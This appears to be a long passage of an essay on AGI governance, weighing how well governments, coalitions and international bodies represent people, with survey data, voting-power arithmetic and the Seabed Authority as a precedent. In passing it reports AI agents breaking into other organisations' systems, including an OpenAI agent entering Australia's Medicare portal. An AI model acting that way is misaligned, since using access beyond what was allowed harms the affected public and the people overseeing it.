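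*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such training as a "hidden ballot" and argues that developers should choose the rule on principle, because no amount of data will make people agree. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines how to make training respect conditions from voting theory. It also discusses a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, which corresponds to a voting rule that can choose by lottery. Given the cycle between a pause, a shared project and separate projects, that rule would give each a one-third chance. Making one irreversible decision this way is alarming, even if it may be a fair way to vary a chatbot's answers.

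Rules that give nobody a reason to lie can be just as awkward. One is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and does what that person wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses this rule and applies several approaches to people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Over thousands of small decisions, random dictatorship lets each view prevail in proportion to its support. But if AGI involves one decision that settles all the others, the rule would let a single person determine the future.

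## How well do governments represent what their own people want?

Most plans for shared control of AGI would divide that control among governments. A government represents its people well if they can choose and remove it, and if its decisions follow what they want or need. Most of the world's governments fail the first condition, and researchers disagree about how well the others meet the second.

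### How many people can remove their government?

At the end of 2025, 74% of the world's population, or about six billion people, lived in autocracies, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026). The report, which sorts governments into four types, comes from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts.

| Type of government | What voters can do | Share of world population | Examples |
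|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the executive | 28% (2.3 billion) | China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Vote in multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough | 46% (3.8 billion) | India, Indonesia, Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Vote in free and fair multiparty elections | 19% (1.6 billion) | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Liberal democracy | The same, with courts and a legislature that restrain the executive | 7% (0.6 billion) | Germany, Japan, South Korea |

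People in closed autocracies cannot vote their rulers out, but electoral autocracies are harder to judge. Zambia was one in 2021 when its voters removed the president, and India's ruling party lost its majority in 2024 and had to find coalition partners. Our World in Data counts 2.2 billion people with democratic rights in 2025, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. India's reclassification as an electoral autocracy accounts for 1.4 billion of the people who lost those rights. If India still counted as a democracy, about 56% of people would live in autocracies instead of 74%.

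The ratings also depend on experts' judgement, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that experts may have become more pessimistic. They looked at countable measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Even on the most generous reading, more than two billion people cannot vote their government out.

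V-Dem rates all nine founding countries of Forethought's proposed AGI project as democracies, and six of them as liberal democracies. The nine together have about 9% of the world's people. The United States, which would hold the most votes, lost its rating as a liberal democracy in 2025. Nord and colleagues find that its elections remain sound for now, but that Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century. Congress would be the main check on an AGI project between elections, and the project could do a lot in that time.

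### Do average Americans get the policies they want?

A fair election doesn't guarantee that the winner will do what voters want. The best-known test of this in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

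Gilens and Page then used regression to estimate how closely policy follows each group's wishes when the other groups' wishes stay the same. A coefficient near zero in the results below means that more support from a group makes almost no difference to whether a policy changes.

| Group | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
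| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On its own, the support of average citizens predicts policy quite well, but it predicts almost nothing once the regression includes the other two groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Ordinary people often get what they want, but mostly because richer people want it too.

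The political scientist Peter Enns thinks this agreement matters more than Gilens and Page allow. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he shows that even on issues where the middle class and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class. This happens because the policies the middle class likes most are usually also the ones the affluent like most. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that such coincidence is not enough. People who get their way by coincidence have no protection if the coincidence ends. AGI could end it, because the people who own the systems and the people whose work the systems replace might want very different things.

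### How strong is the evidence?

The statistics are also less reliable because average citizens and elites usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group politicians are listening to. The correlation between the two groups' support is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) examined how often the method goes wrong, using artificial data in which he knew each group's true influence.

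When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, over half that of the elites, the method still estimated that they had practically no influence in more than 20% of the trials. The published result was only about 2.5 times as likely under a true value of 0.03 as under a true value of 0.41, so it is weak evidence that average citizens have no influence rather than substantial influence. The model also explains less than 10% of the variation in policy outcomes. When neither average citizens nor elites favoured a change, it still happened 23% of the time, so a lot of American policy has causes that the model leaves out.

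One can avoid the regression by counting how often each group gets its way. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6% of the same 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. That difference amounts to one policy every other year and could easily be due to chance. When only the rich favoured a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did.

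These counts are less reassuring than they look. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020) tested 22 definitions of disagreement and found that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence. Most proposals fail, so a group that opposes many proposals wins often even if it has no influence. In Branham and colleagues' data, the middle opposed 107 of the 185 proposals and the rich opposed 78. If Congress had ignored both groups and passed the same number of proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich 87. The actual result was the reverse, so the rich did better than chance would predict, though not by a huge margin.

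The poor get the policies they want less often than the middle class or the rich. Wlezien has reported that a policy change favoured only by the poor happened 18.6% of the time, less often than a change that no income group favoured.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) criticises studies, including an influential one by Gilens from 2005, that look only at issues on which income groups differ. A reader's comment on a blog post about the article illustrates how this can mislead, using a hypothetical case in which politicians treat two groups exactly equally, so that a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support.

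| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who studied only B and C would see support among the poor rise from 30% to 70% with no change in the chance of passing, and might conclude that politicians ignore the poor, although the same two rows would also suggest that politicians ignore the rich.

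Enns splits the real data into policies that the affluent support more than poorer people do and policies that the affluent support less. Within each set, a policy is more likely to pass if poorer people support it more. Combining the two sets hides this pattern, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. But at any given level of support among the poor, a policy is more likely to pass if the affluent support it more.

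In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether that isn't roughly what people have always meant by unequal influence. Enns replied that politicians don't know precisely how far income groups differ on each policy, so something other than attention to the affluent must explain the gap.

Enns's pattern would also appear if politicians listened only to the affluent, and the affluent were always either 20 points keener on a policy than the poor or 20 points less keen. Within either set of policies, when support among the poor rose, support among the affluent would rise by the same amount, and the policy would become more likely to pass. The gap between the two sets would appear as well. Enns has therefore weakened the evidence that ordinary Americans have no influence, but his pattern alone cannot prove that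 they have much. His criticism also applies less directly to Gilens and Page, who used all 1,779 policies, although he argues that other common methods can mislead just as badly.

None of this research covers the very rich, who are a tiny fraction of the people above the 90th percentile and rarely appear in surveys. It also covers only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Another reader of Gelman's post suspects that the richest 1% have most of their influence earlier, because few ideas reach the political agenda without support from some of that group. Lazar and Pascal want a public decision on whether to build AGI at all, but that question has never reached a national ballot.

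American politics is also biased towards doing nothing. Bashir found that changes favoured by at least 80% of average citizens happened only 47% of the time, and changes with that much support among elites only 52% of the time. Doing nothing about AI means companies keep building it, so this bias favours the developers even if politicians pay equal attention to everyone.

### Do other democracies do better?

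*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, finds that published studies show a smaller gap between government responsiveness to rich and poor in the United States than in other developed democracies, even though American election campaigns are unusually expensive. In Germany and the Netherlands, for example, researchers have found that policy follows the wishes of richer or better-educated citizens more closely than those of everyone else. Campaign money can't be the whole explanation there. Members of parliament in both countries are much more likely than their voters to have a university degree, and might share the views of people like themselves.

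The comparison is rough, because the studies use different surveys, periods and definitions of a policy change. Governments also look better when judged by what people gain rather than by what they say they want. Research on taxes and public spending in rich democracies suggests that these policies largely serve the economic interests of the middle class, whose power over them has stayed stable even as inequality has grown. A government might therefore follow opinion loosely and still look after most of its people. Much of this depends on political parties needing middle-income voters.

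### What do people want from AI policy?

AI is a hard case for representation, because policy is changing quickly and few voters know much about it. Americans nevertheless lean heavily towards caution in polls.

| Pollster and date of survey | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Are you more worried that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
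| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, develop quickly 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% |

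These answers are good evidence that people do not want developers to go as fast as they can with no rules, but weaker evidence for any particular policy. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once scientists can show that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against a race to superintelligence, but the other two pollsters do not, and their results point the same way. Gallup's question mixes AI safety with data security, which people may care about for different reasons.

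Gallup also found that about four in five Americans think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others do. Most Americans therefore seem to want their country to lead in AI and to develop it more slowly. These goals may conflict, and a pollster can get a different majority by mentioning China. Pew found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so many of those who want more regulation doubt that the government would do it well.

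People may choose differently in a survey than in a vote, because a survey answer doesn't commit them to a policy's drawbacks. According to a third comment on Gelman's post, Swiss voters often tell pollsters that the rich should pay more tax and then vote against it in referendums. Support for slowing AI could shrink in the same way if opponents spent months telling voters that a slowdown would delay medical treatments or raise prices. Support could also grow after a serious accident.

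### What did governments do?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Since Congress had passed no broad AI law, this would have removed most existing rules without replacing them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill.

The Senate's vote matched public opinion, but public opinion may not have caused it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and they wanted to protect their own powers. When the public and an organised group want the same thing, we can't tell from the result which of them the politicians listened to. Gilens and Page faced the same problem on a larger scale.

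After the Senate's decision, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also allowed the government to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state's law by decree, but a small state might drop its law rather than fight a lawsuit or lose the money. The administration was therefore pursuing an aim that 99 senators had refused to write into law.

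The White House accord of September 2026 came after months in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen notes that the Speaker of the House spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not specify its members, powers or date. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, in an order that does not mention risk.

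The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so it hardly provides the rules that four in five of Gallup's respondents had chosen over speed. Görgen is a critic of the accord, though, and one could defend it as a quick first step that a law may follow.

Britain is a useful comparison because the Labour Party explicitly promised, in its 2024 election manifesto, to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in parliament with 34% of the vote, and there was no coalition partner or president who could block a bill. In a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Yet by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced the bill. Ministers hoped that AI investment would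 revive the economy, and they did not want to drive it away or antagonise Washington.

Labour never asked British voters whether they would give up the promised law to get growth. Voters also care about growth, and a government can reasonably change its plans when circumstances change.

### Why the link between voters and policy is loose

**Elections combine many issues into one vote.** A party can win even if, on each issue, most voters disagree with it. Suppose five voters each choose the party they agree with on at least two of three issues. Three of them agree with Party A on two issues and with Party B on the third, which is a different issue for each voter. The other two agree with Party B on all three. Party A wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters agree with Party B.

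| Voter | Agrees on AI | Agrees on taxes | Agrees on immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party X | Party X | Party Y | Party X |
| 2 | Party X | Party Y | Party X | Party X |
| 3 | Party Y | Party X | Party X | Party X |
| 4 | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y |
| 5 | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y |
| Majority | Party Y | Party Y | Party Y | Party X |

In an election with five voters, Party X can beat Party Y by three votes to two even if a majority prefers Party Y on each issue, which political scientists call Ostrogorski's paradox. Real voters also give some issues more weight than others, and few of them choose a party for its AI policy, so a party can take an unpopular position on AI without losing many votes. Legislators also have to vote on many issues at once. The ban on state AI laws was a few paragraphs in a budget bill of about a thousand pages, and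 the Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said after voting for the bill that she hadn't known the ban was there.

**Companies lobby harder than the public.** If a rule costs five AI companies a billion dollars each and benefits 300 million people by $50 each, the public gains three times as much as the companies lose. But no citizen will spend much time or money to gain $50, while each company can afford hundreds of lobbyists to save a billion. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed the campaign group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Voters may therefore hear both sides, but AI companies or their owners will have paid for much of both.

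**Legislatures have little control over secret projects.** During the Second World War, the United States spent about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Officials hid the money in larger budgets, so Congress funded the project without knowing what it was. Only a few congressional leaders learned its purpose, in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in military spending, but he dropped his inquiries into the project's factories at the request of the Secretary of War. He learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he ordered the bomb's use. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the decision, but by then they could not influence it, and they did not yet know much about the effects of radiation. A government that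 treated AGI as a weapon would have similar reasons for secrecy, and its voters might learn of the project only once it had succeeded.

**Politicians can leave office before the results of their decisions arrive.** Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years, and a president can serve only two four-year terms. A leader who allows a risky AI project can take credit for the investment at once, while any disaster may happen under a successor. Leaders who insist on expensive precautions will rarely get credit for preventing an accident.

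**Governments regulate themselves more leniently than they regulate companies.** They strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. An AI law that restricted companies but exempted the armed forces could leave the most dangerous uses of AI to the state, and voters who asked for regulation might not notice the exemption.

**Foreigners bear risks but have no vote.** In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians have no vote on the American officials who decide what rules apply to OpenAI's training and tests. Even a government that represented its own citizens perfectly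 might accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. Giving other states a vote would only partly solve this, because their governments represent their own people imperfectly too.

### What if governments no longer need their people?

AI could add a deeper problem to these existing ones, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They distinguish the control that people exercise on purpose, for example by voting, from the influence people have because states and companies cannot function without them.

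Governments need taxes, most of which come from people with jobs. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue. Governments also need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. They need educated, healthy workers to keep the economy strong enough to compete with other countries, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to build schools and hospitals. If AI systems did the work and their owners paid the taxes, that reason would be much weaker. Strikes would also lose their power, because nobody would need the strikers' labour.

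Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be poor and badly governed. A ruler who lives on oil money does not have to bargain with taxpayers or invest in their skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government a similar source of income. They propose spreading AI's capabilities widely, so that people stay economically valuable, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

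History gives some support to the argument that governments share power only with people they need. Several countries extended the vote after wars in which they had needed mass participation, and the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after supporters argued that men old enough to be drafted for Vietnam were old enough to vote. But other things were changing at the same time, so these cases do not prove the argument.

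Critics of the analogy can point to Norway, which found a lot of oil and stayed democratic. It already had strong institutions, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Researchers also dispute whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did harm democracy from the 1970s onwards, once governments rather than foreign companies took most of the profits. On either view, it matters a great deal what institutions a country has when the money arrives, so a democracy might escape the intelligence curse if it acts in time.

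Pensioners are another reason for hope. Most of them no longer work and none of them can be drafted, yet politicians in democracies compete to protect their pensions, because pensioners vote. People who lose their jobs to AGI could have the same kind of power. But pensioners live in societies where other people still work, serve in the army and count the ballots, and those people could stop a government that tried to cancel an election. If AGI replaced all of them, the population would have only legal protection, which would depend on whoever or whatever enforced the law.

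People may see the problem coming, perhaps because AI systems warn them, but that is not enough to ensure that they change course. Climate scientists have warned governments in detail for decades, and governments have done much less than those warnings call for. People will also have the most power to insist on protection while employers and states still need them, probably before most people feel threatened. They might use that power in time if AI replaces workers slowly, but legislation may come too late if it replaces them within a few years.

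### Why governments may still be the best available option

The strongest argument for governments as representatives is that voters can remove an elected government for any reason, including reasons polls don't ask about. This argument holds even if governments don't follow public opinion closely. Elections also give politicians an incentive to avoid obvious disasters. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that let its people starve in public would lose power. Scholars dispute borderline cases, but the pattern is striking, and the incentive protects the poor, whose opinions have the least effect on ordinary policy. The threat of losing power works here because famines are visible and slow enough for the government to respond. A secret AGI project, or one that went wrong within days, would not give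 voters the same chance.

Courts can also stop a government between elections. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them the same day. An ambitious president might similarly want to seize an AI company. But the court could stop Truman because the mill owners knew about the seizure and could sue, and because he obeyed the ruling. Nord and colleagues find that in 28 countries, leaders and their ministers have come to respect the constitution less over the past ten years.

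Only governments can force everyone else to comply. A developer that decides to slow down cannot make its rivals do the same, but a state can order all the developers on its territory to stop, and it can inspect their data centres and prosecute those that lie. It can also tax the gains from AI and distribute the revenue to people who own no shares. The weakness of the White House accord is that it does not use these powers, though a later Congress could. Any other body that claimed to act for humanity would probably have to rely on a state's police and courts, or build its own and become a kind of government.

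Bad governments can also improve. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, and that countries such as Brazil and Poland have reversed recent declines in democracy. An elected government that handles AI policy badly can lose office, and its successor can repair the damage unless AGI has made it permanent.

A legislature can make its government represent its people better on AGI without a new constitution. It could vote on major steps separately instead of as clauses in a budget, and require that some of its members, including some from the opposition, have full access to any secret project from the beginning. It could also give courts the power to halt a project that breaks its own rules. Each measure addresses a weakness that the ban on state laws or the Manhattan Project exposed, but foreigners would still have no vote.

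## Can a group of states speak for all humankind?

Suppose three countries with 100 voters each share control of an AGI project. In two of them 51 people favour a policy, and in the third nobody does. If every government follows its own majority, two of the three governments back the policy, although only 102 of the 300 voters (34%) want it. The minority wins even though each government represents its people as well as a majority vote allows, because the system takes a majority vote twice, first within each country and then among the governments. With many countries of equal size, the share of people needed to win falls towards 25%, since a policy needs the support of just over half the people in just over half the countries.

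### How few people could win a vote of states?

Real countries differ greatly in size, which lowers the minimum much further. Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so India and China together have two votes for 35% of the world's population. A majority takes 97 votes. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 97 least populous members have about 280 million people, or 3.5% of the world's 8.2 billion. If each of those governments followed a bare majority at home, fewer than 2% of people could outvote everyone else. Important questions require two thirds of the votes, which the 129 smallest members could supply with less than 9% of the world's population.

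No issue is likely to unite Norway, Libya and Nicaragua against all the large countries, so 2% is only a theoretical limit. But small countries' votes can be cheap to buy. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win their votes in the International Whaling Commission, and there would be far more to gain from buying votes in a body that controlled AGI.

### What should a country's vote depend on?

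The table shows the share of votes that each of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan for an AGI project would have under four formulas. The shares are based on 2025 estimates of population and economic output.

| Country | One vote each | Population | Economic output | Square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 45% | 60% | 26% |
| Japan | 11% | 16% | 8% | 15% |
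| Netherlands | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| New Zealand | 11% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 3% |

**Equal votes** suit a body that mainly protects states from one another, since a small country can lose its independence as completely as a large one. They are much less suitable for a body that claims to follow people's wishes. Forethought objects that around 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Among UN members, the number of such countries is closer to 60, but the objection still holds. Even in the nine-member project, New Zealand would have 66 times as many votes per person as the United States.

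Allocating votes by population treats people equally on paper. It would also give India and China more than a third of the votes in a world assembly, and few smaller countries would join on those terms.

**Votes weighted by money** give rich countries a reason to take part. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on each member's financial contribution, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. The ownership shares in Forethought's plan work the same way.

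**Double majorities** require a proposal to win two counts. The Council of the European Union normally needs the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of the population. If the General Assembly required a majority of states with a majority of the world's people, the smallest group that could win would rise from under 2% of humanity to just over 25%. But blocking a proposal would be easy, since the seven most populous countries could do it, and so could the 97 smallest. That may be an advantage in deciding whether to train a more dangerous AI, because the default would be to wait. It would be a serious weakness if the body had to agree in order to shut one down.

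A member's share of the votes also differs from its share of the power. Suppose three members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a majority decides. Any two can win together, so the smallest has as much power as the others. If one member instead held 51%, it would have all the power.

### Why the square root?

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed that countries in a world assembly should have power proportional to the square root of their populations. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. A citizen decides it only if her vote changes her country's vote and her country's vote changes the assembly's decision.

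Suppose that each of a country's n voters is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. One person tips the result if the others split evenly, and the chance of that is about

√(2/(πn)).

If everyone else votes by coin flip, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is 8% in a country with 101 voters and 0.8% in one with 10,001. The larger country has about 100 times as many voters, but each has a tenth as much influence at home. It therefore needs only ten times as much power in the assembly for citizens of both countries to have equal influence. If it had 100 times as much, each of its citizens would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the smaller country.

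The square root depends on voters being independent, which they are not. If 10,001 people voted by tossing coins, the yes vote would nearly always fall between 49% and 51%. Real voters follow the same parties and see the same news, so most votes are less close. Suppose instead that support for a proposal is equally likely to be any percentage from 0 to 100. The chance of an even split is then exactly 1/n, or about 1% in the small country and 0.01% in the large one. The large country would need 100 times as much power, so votes would have to be proportional to population.

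Andrew Gelman and the political scientists Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. The square-root rule is therefore easier to defend as a compromise between large and small states than as a way to equalise citizens' voting power. Poland asked the European Union to adopt the rule in 2007, but the other governments refused.

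Penrose's reasoning also depends on elections. In a country without them, an ordinary citizen has no chance of deciding her government's vote, so giving that country a larger weight only strengthens its ruler.

### Votes that stay fixed while populations change

Any formula that counts people rewards a country for having more of them. Forethought would therefore fix the weights at the start, because after AGI a state could add citizens very quickly, for example by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children.

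Giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population would weaken the incentive to grow, because a country would have to quadruple its population to double its votes. But it would reward countries for splitting up. If a country of 100 million people divided into four equal parts, the parts would together have twice as many votes as the original.

Forethought admits that fixed weights become unfair as populations change. If an assembly had given countries one vote for every million people in 1950 and never changed the numbers, Germany would still have 70 votes and Nigeria 37. After 75 years of ordinary births and deaths, Nigeria has about 240 million people and Germany 84 million, so a German would have more than five times the voting weight of a Nigerian.

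The assembly could instead recount populations every ten years and let no country's share of the votes grow by more than a tenth at each recount. Under this rule, Nigeria's share of the votes would have roughly kept pace with its share of the world's population since 1950, while a country that manufactured a billion citizens in a year would gain very little. The members would still have to agree on who counts as a citizen.

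The same contest could take place inside a country. One reader, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a footnoted version of Forethought's note, points out that the fastest-growing faction could take over a democracy and inherit its fixed votes. The reader adds that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Voters might treat national elections as a way to control the AGI project, and one international movement could then win power in several member states at once, which fixed voting weights would not prevent.

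### Should only democracies have seats?

Forethought would restrict the first AGI project to a coalition of democracies. Its least controversial reason is that a global democracy would be less feasible, because it would require the United States to give up a lot of power. Pushing hard for one might also lead Washington to build AGI alone.

Forethought's argument from powers of ten also favours a coalition, since most of the gain in representation comes with the first 100 million people. MacAskill and Hadshar care about the diversity of moral views because it makes it more likely that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful and that the rest have to compromise with them. But the 100 million people would not make the decisions themselves. Each government casts one vote or one block of votes, so a coalition of eight governments can represent at most eight positions. The eight that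 MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to join are the nine founders in Forethought's plan without New Zealand. They are the United States and seven of its allies, all of them rich.

#### What the survey supports

Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the eight likely members.

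The countries match those in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, but Pew's summary is less alarming. In the median country, 31% of adults supported one of the two systems. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, and India, where support for such rule was highest, has about two fifths of the people in those 24 countries. A weighted average is reasonable for predicting a vote of all the world's people, but it doesn't show that most countries lean towards dictatorship. Many people evidently approve of both dictatorship and democracy, since 77% in the median country also called representative democracy a good system. Pew also asked people about their own countries, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may strongly object to a foreign one.

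The survey also undermines the claim that a wider membership would add little diversity. If people in the excluded countries answer so differently from people in the eight, the coalition leaves out views that many people hold. There can be good reasons to keep those views from influencing AGI, but a coalition that does so is choosing among humanity's preferences and shouldn't claim to represent them all.

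#### Autocracies as a risk and as a check

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders must cooperate to do it, and their motives are independent, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If two of the four were dictators certain to agree, the chance would be 4%.

However, dictators from rival countries would probably not agree on who should rule. An American president planning to seize the project might win over a friendly Australian prime minister, but would find it much harder to win over Xi Jinping. A Chinese veto could therefore protect the world from an American takeover better than an Australian one could. But China could also block anything that threatened the Communist Party, such as a rule that the AGI must give honest answers about Chinese politics.

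#### Who would be left out

The eight countries have about 9% of the world's people. Admitting every country that V-Dem rates as a democracy would raise this to about 26%. Including India, which V-Dem rates as an electoral autocracy, would add 18 points more. A disputed judgement by a panel of experts could therefore decide whether 1.4 billion people had a government in the project. If governments made the judgement themselves, they might exclude democracies they disliked.

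A coalition of democracies also needs a rule for members that stop being democratic. The European Union can suspend a country's votes for a serious breach of its values, but only after all the other members agree that the breach exists. For years Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other. It would be even harder to suspend a member that held a majority in an AGI project.

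Exclusion might provoke the race that a shared project is meant to end. Forethought warns that a country facing a possible world government might steal the model's weights, skip safety work or attack the project. It proposes offering outsiders benefits and promising to respect their sovereignty, but such a promise is hard to make credible to a state that cannot enforce it. China also has partners to turn to. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those partnerships are far from an AGI project, but they could grow into a rival one.

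The project could let excluded states veto any use of the AGI against their territory, which would give them some protection without a vote on its other uses. The members would have to build the veto into the system itself, because a written guarantee would not help a state that could already be conquered.

### A body that already acts for mankind

The International Seabed Authority has a legal mandate to act for everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea vests the minerals of the international seabed in "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority has 172 member states, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and the European Union is also a member. Under the treaty, no state may claim any part of the international seabed, and members must share the economic benefits equitably, with particular regard for developing countries.

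All members sit in an Assembly, but a 36-member Council does most of the important work. The Assembly elects the Council in five groups:

- four of the largest consumers or importers of the metals
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same metals from mines on land
- six developing countries with special interests, such as small islands
- eighteen countries chosen to balance the world's regions.

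The seats reflect countries' stakes in mining, not their populations. The voting rules further protect the large stakeholders. An ordinary decision of substance needs two thirds of the Council, but three countries can block it if they form a majority of any one of the first three groups. The rules can also favour mining. If the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council has to approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in each group with blocking power, vote against it. Two of the four big investors can therefore get an application approved even if nearly every other member opposes it.

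The rules for commercial mining, by contrast, need consensus. Negotiators have worked on them for years but did not finish them at the July 2026 session. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others complain about the delay. Only 85 member states attended that month's Assembly. IISD also reports complaints that the Council approved several decisions in the last hour of its session after discussing them only in private.

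#### Nauru starts the clock

In June 2021 a single small member, the Pacific island state of Nauru, with about 12,000 people, triggered a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules. It did so by announcing that a company it sponsored intended to apply for a mining contract. The company was a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to mine the Pacific seabed. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to consider an application anyway, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could refuse.

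The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules, and the subsidiary has still not applied. But the clause allowed a country with about 0.00015% of the world's population to set the timetable, on behalf of a foreign company, for a body that acts for all humankind. Nauru will also have a seat on the Council in 2027 and 2028. An AI company could likewise look for a small state to sponsor it in an organisation where states have equal votes.

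#### The United States goes its own way

The United States never joined the convention, so the Authority's decisions do not bind it. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under US law instead. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. These licences rely on a 1980 American law whose legality under international law is disputed, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

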